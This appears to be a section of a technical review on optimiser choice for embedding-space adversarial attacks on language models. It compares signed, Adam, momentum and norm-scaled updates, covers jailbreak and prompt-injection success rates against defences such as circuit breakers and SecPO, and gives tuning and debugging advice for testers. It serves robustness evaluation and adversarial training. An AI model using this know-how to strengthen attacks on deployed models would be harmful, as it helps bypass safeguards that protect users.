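The attack whose steps aligned least with the exact gradient succeeded more than three times as often as the attack whose steps aligned with it perfectly. Alignment was a poor predictor of success in this experiment, although researchers on image models have criticised signed steps for pointing away from the gradient. Ciosek and colleagues also found only a noisy relationship on Llama 2 between the success rate and the cosine of the angle between step and gradient.

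One possible explanation is that the updates divide their step length differently between tokens. The predictor learned from gradients that the researchers had scaled to length 1 for each token separately, so its predictions probably spread the movement over the whole request. An exact gradient can be much larger for a few tokens, and scaling it as a whole would then barely move most of the others. A signed step moves every token equally far, which may be why it did better. If so, an exact gradient scaled token by token might do just as well. Ciosek and colleagues don't test this, and they don't specify how their norm-scaled attack scales the exact gradient.

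### Results that combine several changes

Researchers have also credited other update rules with stability. Biswas and colleagues, who optimise mixtures of tokens, added Adam to their method to "improve and stabilize" the descent. This is compatible with the claim for signed steps, since their attack multiplies token weights instead of adding to embeddings. But without measurements, these descriptions are weak evidence of stability.

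Momentum appears in a strong recent attack on tokens. *Claudini* (2026) describes attacks that an automated research process discovered. One of them reached a success rate of 40% on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model for screening content. That was the highest rate in its set of experiments, leaving out methods that exploited flaws in the scoring. The attack averages its embedding gradients over time:

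$$m \leftarrow \mu m + (1-\mu) g$$

The factor $1-\mu$ keeps the average at the same scale as a steady gradient, so unlike heavy-ball momentum it doesn't lengthen the steps. The attack then uses cosine similarity to find replacement tokens whose embeddings lie in the right direction, using the full direction of the averaged gradient and not its signs. It also combines a candidate-selection method from earlier research with a new schedule that makes coarse replacements first and finer ones later. The 40% figure is for the whole combination, so it's unclear how much momentum contributed.

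An attack can likewise fail for reasons other than its update rule. Geisler and colleagues observe that earlier ordinary gradient attacks on language models had largely failed. They got much better results by controlling the error that comes from treating tokens as continuous mixtures.

Tao and colleagues optimised images fed to models that also read text, but compared only variants of signed momentum, so the effect of taking the sign can't be estimated from their results. The developers of circuit breaking also attacked a model through its images, using 1,000 steps of PGD, and reported that their defence reduced harmful responses by 84%. They report no comparison with another update rule, so a weak optimiser could have inflated that figure, as it may have done in their text experiments.

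*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) made a more careful comparison, but for training model weights rather than optimising inputs. It trained language models with 160 million parameters and tuned both the step size and the momentum for signed momentum. Signed momentum closed 96% of the gap in prediction quality between ordinary gradient descent with momentum and Adam, but Adam reached the same quality as signed momentum with three quarters of the training budget. In an embedding attack, too, a rule could come very close to the best one in final quality and still be noticeably slower, and a test that only records success after 200 steps would miss this. Because the experiment was on training, it doesn't show which rule an attacker should choose.

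### How well each experiment isolates the update

The table ranks the evidence on attacks by how much of each result the update rule could explain.

| Evidence | Comparison | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues, exact gradients | One signed step against one norm-scaled step | Different perturbation limits, chosen for predicted gradients |
| The circuit-breaker re-test and Nafis's repeat | Many signed steps against many plain steps | New starting text, step lengths that differ greatly; in Nafis's repeat, also the number of steps and the stopping loss |
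| Schwinn and colleagues | Signed descent against three or four other rules | Unknown, since they publish no results for the other rules |
| *Claudini* | Momentum as part of a larger method | All the other parts of the method |

This section starts with the experiment by Ciosek and colleagues because it used the same models, requests and exact gradients for both update rules, changing only the shape and length of the step. A few more runs with matched step lengths would separate those two effects. Of the experiments in this section, it is also the least like an ordinary embedding attack, which takes many steps and often has no limit on the perturbation.

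The re-test is closer to normal practice, and its improvement is larger than any difference between single steps in the table from Ciosek and colleagues. It still ranks lower because many settings changed at once. The informal comparison by Schwinn and colleagues covers the most update rules on the right kind of attack, and it would rank first if they published the success rates and step sizes behind it. None of these experiments provides a success rate for Adam or heavy-ball momentum on the same embedding attack as signed descent.

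## How to compare updates fairly and choose one

A fair comparison changes only the update rule. The published experiments on language models also changed step lengths, perturbation limits or starting texts, so a tester choosing a rule for a particular model may have to run a new comparison. This also helps to show whether an attack failed because the model was robust or because the optimiser stalled.

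### What to keep the same

A fair comparison uses the same loss, starting vectors, requests, judge and checkpoints for every update rule. The loss differs if one version sums over target tokens and another averages over them. Changing the starting text along with the rule can also hide the rule's effect, as it did in the circuit-breaker re-test.

Each method should get the same number of gradient calls, rather than the same number of steps. Most methods compute one gradient per step, but a method that computes a second gradient after a trial step should get half as many steps.

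Numerical precision can bias the comparison towards one rule without anyone noticing. Many models run in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, a typical size for an embedding value, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, and any change smaller than half that gap rounds away. A signed step of 0.001 is large enough to change the value, but a plain step with α = 0.001 and a gradient entry of 0.00035 is only 0.00000035, which has no effect however often the attack repeats it. Storing the perturbation in 32-bit numbers lets such small steps add up.

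The precision of the model's weights can matter too. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, reports that the token attack GCG succeeded on 5 of 40 requests (12.5%) against a robust version of Zephyr-7B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and on 10 of 40 (25%) against the same model uncompressed. With so few requests, some of the difference may be chance.

### A separate step-size search for each rule

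Because α means something different in each rule, each rule needs its own search range. One way to make the ranges comparable is to start from the distance a step covers. Suppose the steps should cover between 0.1% and 100% of a typical embedding's length, which was about 1.28 in the earlier Llama-based example. For one token with 4,096 coordinates and a gradient of length 0.1, the ranges are:

| Rule | Smallest α | Largest α |
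|---|---|---|
| Signed, or Adam | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| Norm-scaled per token | 0.00128 | 1.28 |
| Plain | 0.0128 | 12.8 |
| Heavy-ball momentum, decay 0.9, long attack | 0.00128 | 1.28 |

Seven step sizes, each about three times the last, cover a thousandfold range. If the best one is at either end of the range, the search should continue past that end. Each update rule should get the same number of trial runs, because momentum and Adam have extra settings, and tuning those would otherwise give them more chances to do well.

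The requests used for choosing α should not appear in the final test. Suppose a rule's true success rate is 80% at all seven step sizes, and the tester tries each on 50 requests. If the seven results were independent, the best of them would average about 87% by luck. Using the same 50 requests for every step size makes the results less independent, which shrinks this overestimate but doesn't remove it.

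The tester should then report success at every step size, not just the best one. The numbers in this table are invented to show why:

| Step size, relative to the rule's best | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% | 62% |
| One third | 41% | 79% |
| Best | 92% | 84% |
| Three times | 28% | 80% |
| Ten times | 0% | 58% |

Rule A is stronger because its peak is higher, but Rule B tolerates a wider range of α. Rule B stays within ten points of its peak over a ninefold range, while Rule A does so at only one tested value. Rule A is the better choice for a careful audit of one model. But if a tester used one fixed α on three models, and it was right for one, three times too small for another and three times too large for the last, Rule A would average 54% and Rule B 81%. A report that gave only one result for each rule could support either choice.

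#### Repeats and paired results

One run per setting isn't enough when the attack involves chance. *MIXAT* reports three runs of several text attacks on the same model, which Xhonneux and colleagues had trained on embedding attacks. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time in the three runs. Results varied much less for models that were very weak or very robust. An embedding attack with a fixed start has fewer sources of chance, but several seeds are still needed if starting vectors are random or if prompts or responses are sampled.

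Comparing the rules request by request makes the test more sensitive. Suppose one rule succeeds on 150 of 200 requests and another on 138. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates, roughly 69–81% and 63–75%, overlap. But if 18 requests succeeded only with the first rule and 6 only with the second, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the rules were equally effective.

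### When an attack fails

A failed attack is little evidence of robustness until the tester has ruled out a weak search. Chen and colleagues, who developed the SecPO defence, give an example from prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in untrusted text hijack a model. When Llama 3.1 8B was protected by an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, fixed-template attacks succeeded in only 1.8% of cases, while attacks that adapted to the model succeeded in 85% to 95%. Two of the adaptive attacks could make up to 800 attempts per case, which accounts for some of the gap, but the most successful one used a specially trained attacker model and made only ten.

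A quick check for an embedding attack is to remove the perturbation limit. Unconstrained vectors can make a model output even random text, so if they can't make a short target likely, the fault is probably in the optimiser or the gradient. Another quick check is to run the same settings on an undefended model.

To find the fault, the tester needs to log each step's loss, gradient length and perturbation length, and the share of coordinates whose gradient changed sign since the previous step.

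| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The loss climbs or becomes undefined, and the perturbation keeps growing | Divergence | Divide α by ten, or cap the gradient's length |
| The loss is flat and the perturbation has hardly moved | Steps too short, or lost to rounding | Multiply α by ten; store the perturbation in 32 bits |
| The loss is flat and most gradient entries are exactly zero | A saturated loss or low precision | Compute the loss in higher precision, or use the logit loss |
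| Most gradient signs flip at every step | Oscillation | Halve α and restart from the best point so far |
| Most coordinates stay at the limit | Either success or a poor match between rule and limit | Check which way the gradient points |

The loss can stay flat while the perturbation is still moving. In the tilted valley from earlier, the stalled signed run had a completely flat loss although every coordinate moved by α at each step. Raising α, the natural response to a flat loss, would have made things worse. The flipping signs distinguish this case from one where the perturbation isn't moving.

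Another useful number is the actual fall in loss divided by the fall the gradient predicted. A ratio near 1 means the linear approximation still holds and α could probably be larger. A ratio near or below zero means the step was too long. In the earlier example with one curved coordinate, the ratio was 0.06 for the plain step and 0.80 for the signed step. If the ratio stays far from 1 even for very short steps, and rounding error doesn't explain it, the gradient may be wrong because of an error in the code or a defence that hides the true slope.

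The best permitted point is often on the boundary, so coordinates at the limit aren't a problem in themselves. Under a Euclidean limit, the perturbation at such a point has the same direction as the negative gradient, so the cosine between them is 1. The signed run that stopped in the ball example had a cosine of 0.62, a sign that norm-scaled steps could still lower the loss. Under a maximum-norm limit, the tester can count the coordinates at the limit that a step along the current negative gradient would move back inside. If many remain there, α is probably too large or, with momentum, the accumulated gradient is out of date.

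### Low loss without success

An optimiser can minimise the loss and still produce a poor attack, because the loss is only a proxy for success. For example, the attack may overfit the target, making it likely but spoiling the rest of the response.

Schwinn and colleagues saw signs of this in their Harry Potter unlearning test. Larger perturbations were associated with lower success rates and higher perplexity, which uses a language model to measure how unnatural the text is. Adding vectors also lowered success rates, from 25.5% with one vector to 20% with twenty for individual attacks, and from 30.9% to 25.5% for universal attacks. They attribute this to overfitting the target, which is easier with more vectors, and say that using a single vector, or sharing one perturbation across all the questions, helpfully restricts the attack.

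The explanation is plausible, but perturbation size is tied to the number of vectors and the number of steps, which could also matter. With α = 0.001, twenty vectors can together move a distance of 2, the largest that Schwinn and colleagues plot, in seven steps, while one vector needs about 31. The plot can't separate the effects of these three variables. On TOFU, a second unlearning test based on invented facts, the number of vectors made almost no difference.

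Overfitting is compatible with the same paper's finding that lower loss coincided with more toxic responses on Llama 2. Lowering the loss should help while the target is still unlikely, but once the model produces the target reliably, further steps help little and can still damage the rest of the response. This would also explain why, in the preprint, universal perturbations from the last step did worse than those from earlier steps.

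#### Keeping the best step

An attack should save intermediate perturbations as well as the final one. Keeping the one with the lowest loss protects against overshooting and oscillation, but not against overfitting, because an overfitted perturbation may have the lowest loss. It is safer to generate responses at several checkpoints and use the judge to choose among them. For a universal attack, the tester can choose the checkpoint on one set of requests and report its success on another.

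Limiting the perturbation addresses the cause more directly, as the box around the vocabulary did in the study of clipped embeddings. Using fewer vectors or stopping once the target is likely might have a similar effect. A limit that is too tight prevents the attack from working at all, so the tuning search should include the limit too.

#### Counting several attempts

Checking many points, or sampling many responses, raises the success rate even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. *MIXAT* reports a milder version of this effect in tests that sampled ten responses per request from a robust Llama 3 model. Raising the sampling temperature hardly changed the average success rate but increased the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

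Counting any success is reasonable when a single harmful answer or leaked fact would do damage, but the baseline then needs equally many attempts. In the Harry Potter test, the 30.9% figure came from up to 100 steps per question and counted answers decoded from every layer of the model. The preprint by Schwinn and colleagues reports that the best attack reached 25.5% when only the model's ordinary output was counted, less than the 27.8% from repeated sampling with no attack.

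Counting a run as successful if it succeeds at any checkpoint may also favour some update rules. Once the target is likely, plain descent may give much the same response at every checkpoint, while signed descent keeps changing the input and could score higher only because its attempts are more varied. Reporting success at one checkpoint chosen in advance, alongside success at any checkpoint, would reveal this.

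### Short attacks inside adversarial training

Attacks inside adversarial training use few steps because they are rerun for each batch of examples. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the total computation in a closely related method that perturbs a model's hidden layers. If the attack's computation is proportional to its number of steps, using four steps would reduce the total by a third, and using sixteen would increase it by two-thirds. The paper instead reduces computation by running the attack on a smaller copy of the model. Removing a quarter of the neurons in the copy's feed-forward blocks cut computation by about 20%.

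With so few steps, the step count $T$, the step length and the limit ε have to fit together. An attack that starts from zero needs a total path of at least ε to reach the boundary, and one that starts at a random point may need up to 2ε plus some slack. Writing $\ell$ for the Euclidean length of one token's step, a reasonable starting point is

$$T\ell \approx 2\varepsilon \text{ to } 2.5\varepsilon$$

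For ten norm-scaled steps, this makes α between 0.2ε and 0.25ε. For signed steps, α has to be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. With ε = 0.128 and d = 4,096 coordinates, a step of 0.25ε corresponds to a signed α of 0.0005. Halving the number of steps or doubling ε means doubling α.

If α is too small, the stated limit is misleading. Ten steps of 0.02ε from zero cover at most 0.2ε, so the model never trains on perturbations near the limit. This matters because Fu and Wang prove, for their simplified transformers, that the bound on errors under attack improves as the training limit grows. They assume that training uses the worst perturbation within the limit, which an attack with such short steps can't reach. If α is too large, the perturbation jumps from one side of the ball to the other.

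#### Three published choices

| | Xhonneux and colleagues | *MIXAT* | SecPO trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack changes | Every token of a harmful request | Every token of a request, paraphrased half the time | Ten added vectors near an injected instruction |
| Attack steps | 10 | 10 | 5 or 10 |
| Update | Projected gradient descent | As in Xhonneux and colleagues | AdamW, α = 0.0005 |
| Euclidean limit per token | 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding length | 0.075, presumably on the same scale | None given |

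*MIXAT* keeps the embedding attack of Xhonneux and colleagues but, half of the time, applies it to a persuasive paraphrase of the harmful request instead of the request itself. The main measure is the share of 40 requests on which at least one of several text attacks succeeds. On Zephyr-7B, this was 67.5% after the original training, 77.5% after training on paraphrases alone and 15% with the combination. On Llama 3 8B, the combination reduced it from 82.5% to 25%. The combined method trains for two passes through the data instead of the original five, but the shorter training doesn't explain the gain, since a shortened version of the original method scored 75% on Zephyr-7B.

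These improvements are much larger than most of the differences between update rules reported so far, and they required no new optimiser. In training, a starting point closer to real attacks may matter more than the direction of each step. The adversarial examples also need to be updated as the model changes during training. Preparing them all in advance on the untrained model raised the success rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3.

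The SecPO paper's result is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues started their ten vectors from the embeddings of common words and optimised them to make the model follow the injected instruction. They then trained the model to prefer a response that ignored that instruction. The table shows the success of fixed text attacks on the trained model and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

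| Training attack | Attack steps | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text only | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors scattered through the injection | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Vectors scattered through the injection | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

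Ten steps gave more protection than five for every placement, but also a lower MMLU-Pro score, and no version beat training on fixed text. Chen and colleagues therefore used text attacks for the rest of their work.

The embedding-trained models were tested only against fixed attacks, so the results can't show whether training on embedding attacks would have helped against stronger attackers. Fixed attacks can miss a large improvement. Another model was trained with the same loss on strong text attacks found by search. It scored 2.3% against fixed text attacks, slightly worse than the 1.8% for training on fixed text, but an adaptive attack succeeded against it in only 29.2% of cases, compared with 89.1% after fixed-text training.

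The damage to general ability is harder to dismiss, and the missing limit may have contributed to it. Ten of these AdamW steps can move a vector by about 0.32. That would be a quarter of a typical embedding's length if Llama 3.1's embeddings are similar in size to those in the earlier example. Xhonneux and colleagues allow 5% to 10%. The comparison is rough because SecPO adds its vectors to the text rather than changing the text's tokens. Chen and colleagues tried only one optimiser and one step size, so their result is not evidence against AdamW in particular.

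The final test should use a longer attack than the training did, and preferably a different update rule. A model can learn to resist the exact steps it saw in training, as the GPT-2 model trained on one-step attacks did.

### Which rule to choose

These are starting points for the step-size search, not replacements for it.

| Situation | Rule to try first | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the perturbation and little time to tune | Signed, α near 0.001, with several checkpoints | Moderate: one step size worked on many models, but no published test compares tuned rules |
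| Maximum-norm limit | Signed | Good for images, where theory and experiments agree; tuned plain steps come close |
| Euclidean limit on each token | Norm-scaled per token | Good in theory and on images; untested against signed steps in long attacks on language models |
| Only one step per example | Signed | Limited: ahead on three language models, but with limits that may not match |
| About ten steps in adversarial training | The rule that suits the limit, with steps that can cross the permitted region | Limited: the methods work, but nobody has isolated the rule |
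| Universal attack with a few sampled prompts per step | Momentum or Adam, with a falling step size | Weak: mostly theory and image experiments |
| A very low loss on one prompt | Adam, or signed steps with a falling α | Weak: small worked examples and results from related tasks |

Before claiming that a model is robust, a tester should run at least two tuned update rules and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds. The tester doesn't need to know which rule is better, because one genuine success shows that the model can fail on that request. The second rule should compute its steps differently from the first. Signed descent and Adam take nearly the same early steps and may stall in the same places, so pairing either with norm-scaled descent is more informative than pairing them with each other.
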